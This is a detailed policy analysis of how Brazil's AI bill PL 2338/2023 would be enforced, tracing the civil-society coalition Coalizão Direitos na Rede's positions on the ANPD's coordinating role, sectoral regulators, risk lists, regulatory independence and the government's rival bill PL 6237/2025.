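# Coalizão Direitos na Rede on who should enforce Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

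## The coalition, the bill and the proposed oversight system

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, or the Rights in Network Coalition) is an alliance of more than 50 Brazilian civil-society and academic organisations that work on digital rights. It has taken part in Brazil's debate over AI legislation since 2020 and now focuses mainly on PL 2338/2023 in that debate. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced this general AI bill in May 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025.

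The bill grants rights to people affected by AI systems, sorts systems by risk and sets stricter duties for high-risk ones. To enforce these rules, the Senate's text creates the Sistema Nacional de Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial (SIA), a network of public bodies that the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would coordinate. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) was commenting on AI legislation before the SIA was proposed, so it matters which draft each comment addressed.

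### The coalition and its interventions

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) said in a submission to the Senate that it had 51 member organisations, working mainly on internet access, freedom of expression, data protection and privacy. Members had already worked on two of Brazil's main digital laws: the Marco Civil da Internet, the basic internet statute, and the general data protection law (LGPD), which the ANPD enforces.

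By August 2025 the list had grown to 53. It includes the consumer associations Idec and PROTESTE, the research centres InternetLab, IRIS and IP.rec, several university groups, an association of community radio stations, a hacker club and Wiki Movimento Brasil.

The coalition's AI working group handles this subject. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a letter to the Chamber's special committee on AI, lists Paula Guedes, the group's consultant, and Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS as the group's contacts. Janaina Spode signed the letter as the coalition's executive secretary. The letter does not cover how the 53 members vote or what happens when one disagrees with a position.

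The coalition's documents have been produced in different ways. The director of one member, the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN), sent the 2022 submission on behalf of the coalition's members. A year later, three LAPIN researchers wrote a technical note on the bill "for and with the support of" the coalition, and another member, Me Representa, reviewed it. The note counts as a coalition document, but it is probably weaker evidence of what all the members think than a letter from the secretariat. Members also publish under their own names, and there is no reason to assume that the coalition endorses everything they say.

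The main interventions, in order:

- In June 2022 CDR sent its submission to the commission of jurists that the Senate had asked to draft an AI law.
- On 14 June 2023 it published a letter of support for PL 2338/2023.
- In August 2023 it published the technical note, in which Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) set their own wording beside the bill's.
- In 2024 it made submissions to the Senate's temporary committee on AI and issued an open letter.
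- In August 2025 it sent the Chamber two briefings, the "knowledge pills" of the letter's title, and asked deputies for meetings in Brasília.

The coalition has also run a training course on AI for deputies and their staff.

Not much of this is about enforcement. The 2022 submission covers the definition of AI, competition, copyright and risk levels. In it, CDR also called for the competition authority Cade and other bodies to adapt their procedures to digital markets and bring in people who can analyse how algorithms behave. The 2023 note has a chapter on the legal nature and powers of the authority that would enforce the bill. Azevedo and colleagues also list that authority among a few points that needed more debate, along with facial recognition, public security and the uses the bill would ban outright.

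The two 2025 briefings cover rights and risk classes but do not address the enforcement chapter. Later that year, a single coalition member, Data Privacy Brasil, proposed detailed changes to that chapter's text.

### How the enforcement chapter changed

PL 2338/2023 followed PL 21/2020, a short bill of principles that the Chamber passed in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. CDR complained about the haste. Article 8 of the earlier bill left regulation to sectoral bodies with technical competence in the matter, and the bill included no general oversight arrangement. Azevedo and colleagues listed this gap among the criticisms the bill drew on its way to the Senate.

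The Senate responded in 2022 with a commission of 18 jurists. The commission heard 54 speakers at its hearings and received 103 written submissions, according to Senator Eduardo Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), a report to the committee that later took over the subject. The jurists finished in December 2022 with a report of more than 900 pages and a draft law. Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced that draft as PL 2338/2023.

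The new bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), provided for a lead authority but did not name one. Under article 32, the executive would designate the "competent authority" that was to apply the law. CDR supported this version in June 2023, and LAPIN's researchers analysed it in August. When they wrote about the authority's legal nature and powers, the government had yet to choose the body and could, under that text, have placed it almost anywhere in the administration.

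A temporary Senate committee took over the bill in August 2023, with Gomes as rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text. ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), a set of proposals from May of that year, argued for a coordinated approach in which the authority would have a leading role. It reasoned that data protection, the right the ANPD exists to protect, already spans the public and private spheres. The ANPD was seeking more responsibility for itself, so its argument is not neutral evidence, but the Senate reached the same position. Over 2024, Gomes's drafts created the SIA and named the ANPD as its coordinator.

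Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, lists a revised text in July, another in November and two more in early December. The committee postponed its decision on 9 July, the same day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests for delay. In September it held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, where the speakers included a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council in Washington and a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of Industry.

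One late dispute was over the ANPD's own powers as coordinator. The draft made it the "residual regulator", with full powers over any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. Rogério wanted to delete this article, as did Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, who objected that the draft granted the same power twice, in articles 46 and 47, and concentrated too much authority in one body.

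In his supplementary opinion of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes kept the residual power and reworded article 47 to stress that the power applies only where no sectoral regulator exists. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reproduced the articles now before the Chamber in an October contribution, and there the power appears only in article 47, without the earlier duplicate.

The committee approved its text on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate adopted it on 10 December, with four senators recorded as opposed. Senators changed some wording in article 44, which covers the public database of high-risk systems, and rejected the amendments still pending.

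Paula Guedes, of the coalition's working group, welcomed the text in Brasil de Fato (2024) for securing a minimum of safety in the use of AI, but said the Chamber should take up further amendments and topics. She was speaking as an individual, so her comment is weak evidence of the coalition's position on the SIA.

### The parts of the SIA

In Gomes's substitute of 3 December the system takes up articles 45 to 54. The committee revised that text once more before the vote, so small differences from the passed version are possible. Articles 46 to 49 kept their numbers, as Data Privacy Brasil's copy shows. Under article 45 the SIA has four components:

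- The ANPD is the competent authority and coordinator (articles 45 to 47 and 49). Article 4 defines the competent authority as a federal body with technical and decision-making autonomy. The ANPD would issue general rules and represent Brazil in international AI bodies, the latter under the executive's coordination.
- The sectoral authorities (articles 45 and 48) are the federal executive bodies that already regulate a particular field of economic or government activity. They would write the specific AI rules for their fields and enforce them there.
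- The Permanent Council for Regulatory Cooperation on AI, or CRIA (article 53), would produce guidelines and serve as a standing forum between the ANPD, the sectoral authorities and civil society. It may suggest actions to the SIA, carry out studies, hold public debates and spread knowledge about AI. The ANPD coordinates it.
- The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists, or CECIA (article 54), has the task of guiding and supervising the responsible development and use of AI from a technical and scientific standpoint.

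In a legal opinion of November 2025, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) treated the competent authority and the sectoral authorities as the two central actors. That looks right, because neither CRIA nor CECIA receives any power to make binding rules, open an investigation or impose a fine.

CRIA has some indirect influence. The ANPD must start from CRIA's guidelines when it sets general criteria for algorithmic impact assessments, the studies of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights (article 25). CRIA also helps draw up guidelines on protecting workers (article 58) and promotes research into environmental certification (article 61). CECIA's role is less defined, since article 54 is a single sentence that leaves the details to later regulation.

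Articles 53 and 54 do not set the number of seats on these bodies, the terms of office or who nominates members. The text defines the sectoral authorities but does not list them. Under article 45, the federal executive would decide, by decree or other act, which bodies other than the ANPD join the system. The government would therefore keep some of the discretion that article 32 gave it in 2023. It could no longer choose the coordinator, but it would still choose much of the rest of the system.

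Article 4 defines sectoral authorities as bodies of the federal executive only. Read literally, this excludes the judiciary, which includes some of the public bodies with the most experience of AI rules. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, issued rules on AI in the judicial system in 2020, and the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes from campaign advertising in 2024. The same reading excludes state and municipal regulators, although the bill's rules are national and apply to public bodies at every level.

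Cade is a federal body, but it does not fit neatly into the definition of a sectoral authority, because article 45 does not list it by name and its remit is competition across the whole economy. Members of the SIA must immediately tell Cade about anything they find that could matter for competition law. Where there are concrete signs of an offence, Cade may order developers of high-risk systems to open their training, validation and test data (article 49). This partly meets CDR's 2022 request, though the article does not mention the specialist staff that the coalition wanted.

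Private bodies are not members of the SIA. Brasil de Fato described the system as a mix of state bodies, self-regulation entities and experts, but article 45 of the 3 December text does not list self-regulation entities among the members. They appear in article 41, which lets AI companies form voluntary non-profit associations. Such an association may set technical criteria for its members and criteria for when to ask the authorities for precautionary measures, but this does not make it one of the authorities.

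Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed three seats in the SIA for employers' confederations. Gomes rejected the proposal, arguing that the system exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different sectors of society. The same reasoning would apply to seats for organisations like CDR's members, although article 53 involves civil society in CRIA's work.

The SIA as a whole would also carry out periodic studies on whether the law needs updating, under a clause Gomes added (article 78). Rogério had asked for something firmer, a mandatory review by Congress within three years.

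### In the Chamber

The Chamber set up a special committee for the bill on 20 May 2025. According to the company blog Brownpipe, members unanimously elected Luisa Canziani as chair. She had been rapporteur of PL 21/2020 when the Chamber passed it. Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur for the new bill, and the committee had ten plenary sessions to give its opinion.

It has taken far longer than that. In December 2025 the executive introduced its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which would set up the SIA in a separate law. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported Motta's explanation that the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first. A deal would also help procedurally, because the Chamber is the reviewing house for this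 bill under article 65 of the Constitution, and any amendments it makes go back to the Senate for a final decision. Senators could then reject a rewritten enforcement chapter they dislike.

PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as rapporteur on 25 August, during the election campaign. On 1 October 2026, the Senate's news service reported that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached to it. It is unclear whether Ribeiro has presented a report since then.

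## The ANPD as coordinator and the role of sectoral regulators

### From one central body to a network

In the coalition's technical note of August 2023, LAPIN's researchers welcomed the idea of a single central body. Azevedo and colleagues expected it to centralise the interpretation of the law and to guide companies towards practices that protect rights throughout a system's life cycle. The worry is that if a dozen agencies each decide what counts as algorithmic discrimination, neither a company nor the person it turns down for a loan can know what the law requires.

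According to the note, there was no problem with widening the remit of a body like the ANPD, provided that the body also gained powers, money and expert staff. The note did not argue that the ANPD was the best candidate or compare it with any other.

The coalition also wanted the authority to have full powers to supervise, inspect and make rules. The Senate's text gives the ANPD all of those powers only where no sectoral regulator exists, so the coalition got much less centralisation than it asked for.

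Coalizão Direitos na Rede does not seem to have objected to the role the bill gives sectoral regulators. In its 2025 briefing on risk classes, it told deputies that the bill keeps these agencies in the leading role in their own markets, while the coordinator ensures that the law applies consistently. The briefing presents this as a merit of the bill. It also proposes new wording for article 12, which covers the preliminary assessment in which a company works out how risky its system is. The new wording keeps the sectoral regulators' power to simplify or waive the assessment and only adds small companies and startups as an example.

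This looks like acceptance of the network, but the evidence is only a few lines in a document meant to persuade deputies, written after several senators had complained that the ANPD would have too much power. The coalition has said little else about the change. From its 2023 position, it has kept the wish for one body to be responsible for consistency.

### How the Senate's text divides the work

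The most detailed map of these powers is the legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil published in November 2025. The organisation commissioned it from a law professor, Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, and the analysis is hers rather than the coalition's. Palma (2025), in *Opinião Legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, grouped the powers roughly as follows:

| Type of power | Who decides | Examples |
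|---|---|---|
| Reserved to the ANPD | The ANPD alone | General rules on AI; deadlines and procedures for the right to an explanation; the consolidated list of high-risk systems |
| Reserved to sectoral regulators | The regulator of that field | Specific rules for its market; the precise high-risk uses there; review of impact assessments; reports of serious incidents |
| Common | Either one, independently | Sandboxes (supervised trials in which some rules do not apply); accreditation of bodies that assess compliance |
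| Shared | The ANPD, "in collaboration" with others | Reclassifying a system; simplifying impact assessments; the public database of high-risk systems |
| Joint | Both, by agreement | Joint investigations of high-risk systems; guidelines on AI and work |
| Residual | The ANPD, where no sectoral regulator exists | Full power to make rules, inspect and punish |

The ANPD is more accurately described as coordinating the SIA than as supervising it, because article 4 rules out any hierarchy between the members. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) described the ANPD's role as supervision.

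Palma thinks a network is the right choice. Regulators already deal with AI that monitors dams, reads clinical tests and controls motorway traffic, and she doubts that one agency could have the knowledge or the budget for all of it. Companies would also be tempted to capture a "super agency" that regulates them. Existing regulators have procedures, staff and working relationships that a new body would need years to build.

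She is less happy with some of the drafting. The bill lets the ANPD issue "general rules" but never defines them. As written, she argues, this power has no limit, and the ANPD could use it to regulate a subject completely and leave the sectoral bodies nothing to add. She would confine it to four matters:

- cases that a law specifies
- the exercise of the rights in the bill
- safeguards against systemic or urgent risks
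- the coordination of the SIA itself.

This would have both an advantage and a drawback for the coalition. It would probably reduce disputes between regulators over jurisdiction, but the general rules are also most of what remains of the central body the coalition wanted in 2023.

"Collaboration" is also vague. The bill repeatedly requires the ANPD to decide in collaboration with the other members but doesn't specify what happens when they disagree. Palma reads the word as giving them a right to comment, not a veto, and would add that definition to article 4. She presents this as her own interpretation, so a sectoral regulator could well argue that it has a veto.

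Because the common powers let the ANPD and the sectoral regulators each write their own sandbox rules, a company could pick whichever regime suits it. To address this, Palma would limit the ANPD's sandboxes mainly to systems that cut across sectors, carry high or systemic risk, or have no sectoral regulator.

The residual power in article 47 covers only economic activities, so it excludes policing. This gap matters a lot for the coalition, whose strongest demand is a ban on facial recognition for public security. Palma says that public services never truly lack a regulator, because the senior officials in charge will act as one. For police AI, this could mean that the people running a system also regulate it. The ANPD would still have its general duty to protect fundamental rights and could demand information from public bodies that use AI (article 49), but this falls well short of the full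 powers in article 47.

### One bank, two regulators

If a bank uses a model built on customers' personal data to decide who gets a loan, much depends on whether the model counts as high-risk.

The original article 17 of the 2023 bill, which Azevedo and colleagues reproduced, listed systems that assess people's capacity for debt or set their credit rating as high-risk. The committee text that Gomes presented in late 2024 dropped that entry, but its list includes systems that decide access to essential services, including private ones, and a lawyer could argue that credit is one of these. The coalition instead asked deputies in 2025 to put credit scoring back on the list, citing studies that show a high risk of unfair discrimination and arguing that people need credit to exercise other rights.

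If the bank's system is not classified as high-risk, the bill gives a rejected applicant no right to an explanation or a human review, though the data protection law separately lets people request a review of purely automated decisions, including those about credit. The bank also does not have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, and the power of joint investigation does not apply.

There are two ways to restore the label without going back to Congress. If the government brings the banking regulator, presumably the Central Bank, into the SIA, that regulator could add credit scoring to the high-risk uses in its market. Or the ANPD, working with the Central Bank, could reclassify this bank's system after notifying the bank and hearing its defence.

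The text does not settle whether the ANPD could go ahead if the Central Bank disagreed. Palma's reading of "collaboration" would allow it, but article 16 gives sectoral regulators precedence on technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets, and the Central Bank would surely claim that a credit model falls within that provision.

If the model becomes high-risk, the Central Bank writes the specific rules and reviews the bank's impact assessment, while the ANPD sets the general rules, including how quickly the bank must explain a refusal. The boundary is unclear on how often the bank must update its assessment. Article 25 gives one power over this to the ANPD and another to the sectoral regulator, and article 26 gives the ANPD a further power to set general parameters. The sensible reading is that the ANPD sets the outline and the Central Bank the detail, but having three provisions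 on the same interval could lead to a dispute.

The Central Bank could start an investigation under its existing powers over banks, and the ANPD could start one into the use of personal data under the data protection law. Where harm would be hard to repair, the ANPD could also order preventive measures before a case ends. According to Palma, a joint investigation needs both authorities to agree, and neither outranks the other. The bank might therefore have to defend the same model twice and receive contradictory decisions, which Palma describes as a familiar failing of Brazilian regulation.

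The bill does not appoint anyone to settle disputes between regulators. It relies mainly on agreements in which the ANPD and other SIA members set out how they will coordinate. Federal law has a procedure called the "coordinated decision", but it requires at least three public bodies and excludes cases about sanctions, so it would not help if two regulators disagreed over punishing a bank. Palma knows of no case in which the government has used it.

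She proposes an appeal that would suspend a disputed rule, an idea that a research group at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) put forward in April 2024. The Central Bank could challenge an ANPD rule that is not really general, harms the banking sector or creates pointless bureaucracy. The ANPD could challenge a Central Bank rule that contradicts the general rules or breaks an agreement between them. If the appeal failed, the dispute could go to a conciliation chamber in the Attorney General's Office (AGU).

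This would help, though it covers disputes about rules, not about a single bank. It also involves a federal executive body, whereas in its 2023 note the coalition wanted the authority's own leadership to make the final decision.

### Who can extend the risk lists

Credit scoring shows why the power to change the lists is a good test of the whole design. Even a regulator with excellent inspectors may do little about a system the law does not treat as high-risk.

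In its 2023 note, the coalition called for banning several uses, including predictive policing, emotion recognition and autonomous lethal weapons. It expected others to emerge and wanted the competent authority to be able to add them. In May 2024, it wanted the law itself to list high-risk uses and set criteria for adding more. Its 2025 briefing defends the same combination, with the SIA periodically updating an open list.

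These choices guard against different failures:

- **A list in the law** protects against a regulator that is timid, understaffed or under political pressure. The uses are already there when the law takes effect, and the regulator does not have to find the courage to add them.
- **A power to add uses** protects against a slow Congress. Senators were already proposing AI bills in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and Brazil still has no AI law.
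- **Criteria** protect companies against arbitrary additions. They also give organisations like CDR's members something to point to when they demand one.

None of this stops Congress itself from removing systems from the list. Senators dropped credit scoring while rewriting it. Content recommendation systems on large platforms were still in Gomes's late-2024 text but were also removed, and by August 2025 the coalition was asking deputies to put them back.

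The power to ban more uses is stronger than the power to classify more uses as high-risk, because a ban takes a product off the market instead of giving its maker more duties. Coalizão Direitos na Rede told deputies that uses can be added to the list of bans but not removed from it. This is hard to find in the bill's text. Article 13, as the briefing quotes it, has no procedure for adding a ban, and article 15 in Gomes's version lets the SIA add only high-risk uses. If this reading is right, the coalition has not obtained what it asked for in 2023, and its briefing obscures that.

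The Senate kept the power to add high-risk uses but narrowed it in late 2024. Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to give sectoral regulators the impact analysis that decides how to classify a system. Gomes rejected it, arguing that the text already gave those regulators a bigger role.

Izalci Lucas had more success with an amendment to delete large-scale use from the criteria the SIA could use to classify a system as high-risk. Mara Gabrilli proposed keeping the criterion but tying it to a risk of harm. Gomes reconsidered Lucas's amendment and accepted it, explaining that most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden.

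That reason is weak because the criterion was about how widely a system is used, not how much data it was trained on. A credit model that scores millions of people affects far more lives than one used by a small cooperative, even if both were trained on the same data. Eleven criteria remained in Gomes's text, including discriminatory bias and harm to access to essential services, and the SIA needs only one of them. Credit scoring could still qualify, but there is now one less argument for including it.

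The SIA kept its power to extend the list, but two smaller changes shifted some of that power from the ANPD to the sectoral regulators. In Gomes's committee text, both the ANPD and the sectoral regulators had to set transition periods and other terms when they classified a new use, and a company that disputed its classification could petition both. The provisions that Palma quotes from the later text mention only the sectoral regulators.

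The procedure is also slow by design, since any addition first requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. Palma cites an FGV study in which 50.1% of the rules from federal regulatory agencies had no such analysis, so the bill requires more than many agencies now do. She would go further and turn the company's petition into an appeal with suspensive effect. This is fair to a company facing a costly mistake, but it could also let a bank delay its high-risk duties until the appeal ends. There is no sign that the coalition supports her proposal.

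### Is the ANPD the right coordinator?

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, made the opposing case to the Chamber. She argued that most uses of AI involve no personal data, which undercuts the choice of a data protection authority. She proposed sovereign sectoral regulators with a rotating coordinator.

Kaufman may well be right about AI as a whole, and Palma's dams are a good example. But the bill's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and almost every entry on Gomes's list involves judgments about people, such as students, job applicants, patients and migrants. Critical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles are the clearest exceptions. The ANPD's experience is therefore relevant to most of the cases where enforcement matters, which supports the agency's May 2024 argument that data protection already reaches across sectors.

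The ANPD has relevant experience but may lack some of the expertise it would need. Checking whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours, for example, takes knowledge that a data protection office has had little reason to acquire. The coalition concedes roughly this point in its 2023 condition about expert staff.

Rotating the coordinator role among agencies would stop any one of them from using it to expand its authority. But each new coordinator would have to learn the job, and a banking or telecoms regulator might bring its own sector's priorities to the role. Palma argues that the law should name a coordinator that is dedicated to AI and takes a generalist's view. If the sectoral regulators were fully sovereign, no general rules would bind them, and the coalition would lose the consistent interpretation it wanted from a central body.

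The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) also supports the ANPD. Its support carries some weight because the committee includes companies and government as well as academics and civil society.

For industry, a lot depends on how many authorities a company must answer to. Gabrilli proposed an amendment, mostly about health, under which companies would report a serious incident only once, on their sectoral regulator's terms. Gomes accepted part of it, and under the later text these reports go to the sectoral regulator. This removes some duplication and keeps the ANPD as coordinator. It does not resolve the objection of the senators who opposed concentrating power in the ANPD, because the ANPD keeps its residual power.

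Palma worries about the workload that power would bring the ANPD, since it would cover the whole country and activities that do not exist yet. She suggests that the ANPD encourage the creation of new sectoral regulators to share the work. Otherwise, she warns, these activities could go unregulated in practice despite formally having a regulator.

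## Independence and resources

Workload is only part of the problem. In 2023 the coalition was at least as worried about who could put pressure on the authority.

### The coalition's argument

Azevedo and colleagues discuss independence in less than a page of the August 2023 technical note. They argue that others would have reason to pressure the authority because its reading of the law would guide everyone else. The authority would also supervise other public bodies, so the pressure could come from the state as well as from companies. They conclude that it needs protection from both to prevent regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving those it should control. They wanted article 32, under which the executive would choose the authority, to mention this independence.

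The premise about public bodies is well supported. In *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, a 2025 presentation to deputies, ANPD president Waldemar Ortunho Junior said that 349 of the 1,471 security incidents organisations had reported to the agency since 2021 came from the public sector. His list of notable cases includes the national exams institute and the social security institute.

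The note asks for five safeguards, and each blocks a different kind of interference:

- As an autarquia, the authority would have its own legal personality and assets, so a minister could not run it as a department of the ministry.
- With its own budget, it would not have to ask the bodies it inspects for money.
- If its board has the final say, a case ends there unless someone goes to court.
- If directors have secure terms, the president cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome decision.
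- A ban on improper hierarchical appeals stops the losing side from asking a minister to reverse the board.

The ban on appeals still has some use once the board has the final say, because it would prevent disputes over whether a ministry can hear appeals against an agency. In 2006 the Attorney General's Office accepted such appeals against agencies that exceed their powers or depart from government policy. Under the 2019 general law on regulatory agencies, agencies are not hierarchically subordinate to ministries, and a lawyer could argue that this ended the practice.

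The five safeguards protect the authority better against influence from ministers than from companies. A director with a secure term can still hope for a job in the industry afterwards, and none of the safeguards addresses this.

### The ANPD since it became an agency

When the note came out, the ANPD already had the legal form the coalition wanted, because a 2022 law had turned it into an autarquia. It had started work in 2020 inside the Presidency, with 36 posts and a staff borrowed entirely from other bodies. It made its own decisions then, but the Presidency supplied its budget and administration.

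The bigger change was Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), which confirmed a provisional measure of September 2025 and made the ANPD a regulatory agency. The law grants it functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy, which is very close to the coalition's own wording. It also brings the ANPD under the 2019 agencies law, which protects directors during their terms.

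Those terms have grown from four years to five, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). Sitting directors keep their original terms, and a transition rule staggers the new ones. The president still picks the five directors, subject to approval in Congress. One director's term ended on 5 November 2025, and *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) still listed only four directors in August 2026. The reason for the vacancy is unclear, but the vacancy points to a weakness in the coalition's list, because a president who cannot dismiss a director can still leave a seat empty.

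Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) gives the ANPD the final administrative say on how to interpret the data protection law. That power does not automatically extend to a new AI law. PL 2338/2023 would give the competent authority decision-making autonomy, but a minister's lawyers could dispute what that autonomy covers.

The ANPD also remains attached to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security. Every federal agency is attached to a ministry without being subordinate to it, but this ministry is responsible for the Federal Police, which matters for the coalition's concerns about facial recognition. The ministry has provided the ANPD with administrative support since 2023, and Ortunho Junior's cost estimates still include reimbursements to the ministry. The agency might therefore have to investigate a ministry it depends on for support.

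### Staff and money

On paper the ANPD has all or most of the coalition's safeguards. Its budget is much less reassuring. These are the figures Ortunho Junior gave in December 2025:

| Year | Civil servants | Budget (R$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 77 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 |
| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 |
| 2026 | not given | 15.6 (planned) |

The ANPD's staff doubled in three years while its budget fell by 63%. The figures for 2025 and 2026 cover discretionary spending, such as IT, premises and contractors. Ortunho Junior estimated that the ANPD would need R$24.7 million in 2026 to keep operating without expanding, and R$39.0 million to expand as planned. The planned budget would cover about 40% of the larger sum.

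Other agencies have much larger budgets than the ANPD. In the 2026 budget proposal, the telecoms agency Anatel had R$276 million and the film agency Ancine, the next smallest after the ANPD, had R$38 million. Financial autonomy lets an agency manage its money, but the government and Congress still decide how much it gets.

The ANPD wrote in its annual report that its budget had since increased, but it did not give an amount. The final 2026 budget may therefore be higher than planned.

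Staffing looks more hopeful. Law 15.352 converted 797 vacant administrative posts elsewhere in the government into 200 specialist posts and 18 management positions at the ANPD, at no extra cost. It also created 26 other management positions. The specialists will be paid on the same scale as their counterparts at other agencies, which should help with recruitment, but the ANPD must hold a public competition before hiring them. In the meantime, it has selected 213 temporary staff, who were due to arrive in 2026 and can stay for up to five years. Palhares and Villela (2026) say in *Cronologia*, a law firm's history of the agency, that it could have more than 400 staff in 2026.

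Most of this growth is already committed to work other than AI. The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, a September 2025 law on protecting children online, took effect on 17 March 2026, and the government chose the ANPD to enforce it. The agency must set standards for parental controls, assess age checks and fine companies that break the rules. Of the 36 powers in the March decree, 12 come from this statute. When its board voted on its new structure, the ANPD (2026) gave two reasons for reorganising: these duties and its new status as an agency. AI was not the reason for the expansion, and the specialists' job description covers data protection.

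The ANPD may also not have been keeping up before the new duties arrived. In 2025 it completed no sanction cases and published neither of the two regulatory projects it had planned for the year. The sanction cases it decided in 2024 had taken 609 days on average, up from 474 the year before. The agency carried out less than half of its procurement plan by value, against a target of 80%, so a bigger budget alone would not have solved all its problems.

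The ANPD therefore only partly meets the coalition's 2023 condition for giving it a wider role. It is getting more staff, but they have other work to do, and its funding was well short of its own estimate. Its practical AI experience includes a small sandbox with three startups. Ortunho Junior's statement to deputies that the ANPD was preparing to be the central regulator in the SIA shows the agency's intent more than its capacity.

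### Why the government sent its own bill

The executive introduced PL 6237/2025 on 8 December 2025 because the president had not proposed PL 2338/2023. Under article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create ministries or other bodies of the federal administration. The Supreme Court has generally applied the same rule to laws that give executive bodies new duties, and it has held that the president's signature does not validate a law proposed in breach of the rule.

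A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, which creates new councils and gives the ANPD a new role. A company facing a fine could therefore ask a court to strike down the enforcement system on the grounds that the executive should have proposed it. CGI.br (2026), the internet steering committee, described the government's bill as a complement to PL 2338/2023 that avoids this "defect of initiative". In their memorandum, the ministers say more mildly that the executive should propose how to organise itself for its tasks under the AI law.

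In 2018 Congress included an autonomous data protection authority in the data protection law, but President Michel Temer vetoed those articles over the same defect of initiative. He then created the authority, the ANPD, by provisional measure, and its autonomy remained limited until 2022. The constitutional objection was serious, but it also let the executive design a weaker body than Congress had wanted.

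This time the executive proposes to put a council above the regulator. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, attached the bill's full text to a request for a legal opinion and noted that the bill changes what PL 2338/2023 provides. The Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) would be the highest body for national AI policy. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD, who could be outnumbered five to one. The text does not name the ministries, and the CBIA would write its own internal rules, so there is no guarantee of how it would vote.

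The CBIA would deal with research, jobs and industrial development, but some of its powers reach into regulation:

- It approves strategic guidelines for regulating AI, which the ANPD and the sectoral regulators must implement.
- It sets guidelines for coordinating the sectoral regulators' powers.
- It can require the ANPD or a sectoral regulator to open a review of the high-risk uses.
- Its guidelines apply when regulators decide which duties to relax or waive (article 9).

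The CBIA must consult the other members of the SIA before it approves guidelines, but their advice does not bind it.

The ANPD would still issue binding general rules and act as residual regulator. The government's bill would extend its residual power to "economic and social" activities, whereas the Senate's text covers only economic ones. It is unclear whether "social" includes policing, but the ANPD could at least cite the word to argue that it may supervise public services.

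Baumert (2025) reported in *ANPD supports Brazilian government's AI bill, outlines governance plans* that ANPD director Iagê Miola backed the bill the day after its introduction. His support suggests that at least one director did not see the CBIA as a threat. It carries limited weight as an independent judgement, because the bill gives his agency new powers and one of the three ministers who signed the memorandum heads the ministry to which the ANPD is attached.

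CGI.br's response was mild, which is hard to reconcile with its support for the ANPD as coordinator. Its note on the government's bill pointed out that the CBIA would replace the ANPD as the top authority, but welcomed both bills as collaborative. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026), the minutes of the meeting that approved the note, lists representatives of several ministries among those present.

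### The bill against the coalition's criteria

The coalition set out its criteria more than two years before the government proposed the CBIA. This comparison of those criteria with the bill is therefore an inference, not the coalition's own reaction.

The bill does not change two of the five safeguards, the ANPD's legal form and its directors' terms. It has no clause on funds or posts for the ANPD. Congress probably cannot add one, because article 63 of the Constitution bars amendments that increase spending in bills that only the president can introduce. The government would have to find the resources elsewhere.

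The bill falls short of giving the ANPD the final say. The ANPD's board would still decide whether a particular company broke the law, because the CBIA would not hear cases or impose fines, but ministers would influence the rules the board applies. The bill also does not address improper hierarchical appeals. If the 2006 reasoning still holds, a company could argue that a fine contradicts a CBIA guideline and appeal to a minister on that basis. More CBIA guidelines would create more grounds for such appeals.

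The government's side has a good argument. Voters can remove a government whose choices they dislike, but they do not elect the ANPD's directors. AI policy involves choices about jobs, public investment and dependence on foreign technology that go well beyond data protection. The ANPD has no obvious claim to decide how much Brazil should spend on its own AI models, and even its general rules involve political choices, such as how much delay or cost is acceptable to protect a right.

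Policy can be kept separate from enforcement in much of the CBIA's work. Ministers can fund research or plan retraining without affecting any investigation. The power to demand a review of the high-risk list also seems tolerable, because the regulator still decides the outcome.

Article 9 undermines the separation. Suppose the social security institute uses a model to flag suspicious benefit claims, and ministers worry that an impact assessment would delay it. The CBIA could approve a guideline favouring lighter duties for fraud-detection systems, and the regulator would have to observe it when deciding which duties to waive. The institute might then never have to produce the assessment that would have revealed a problem, even though no minister had interfered in a case. This kind of state pressure, which worried the coalition in 2023, would be legal.

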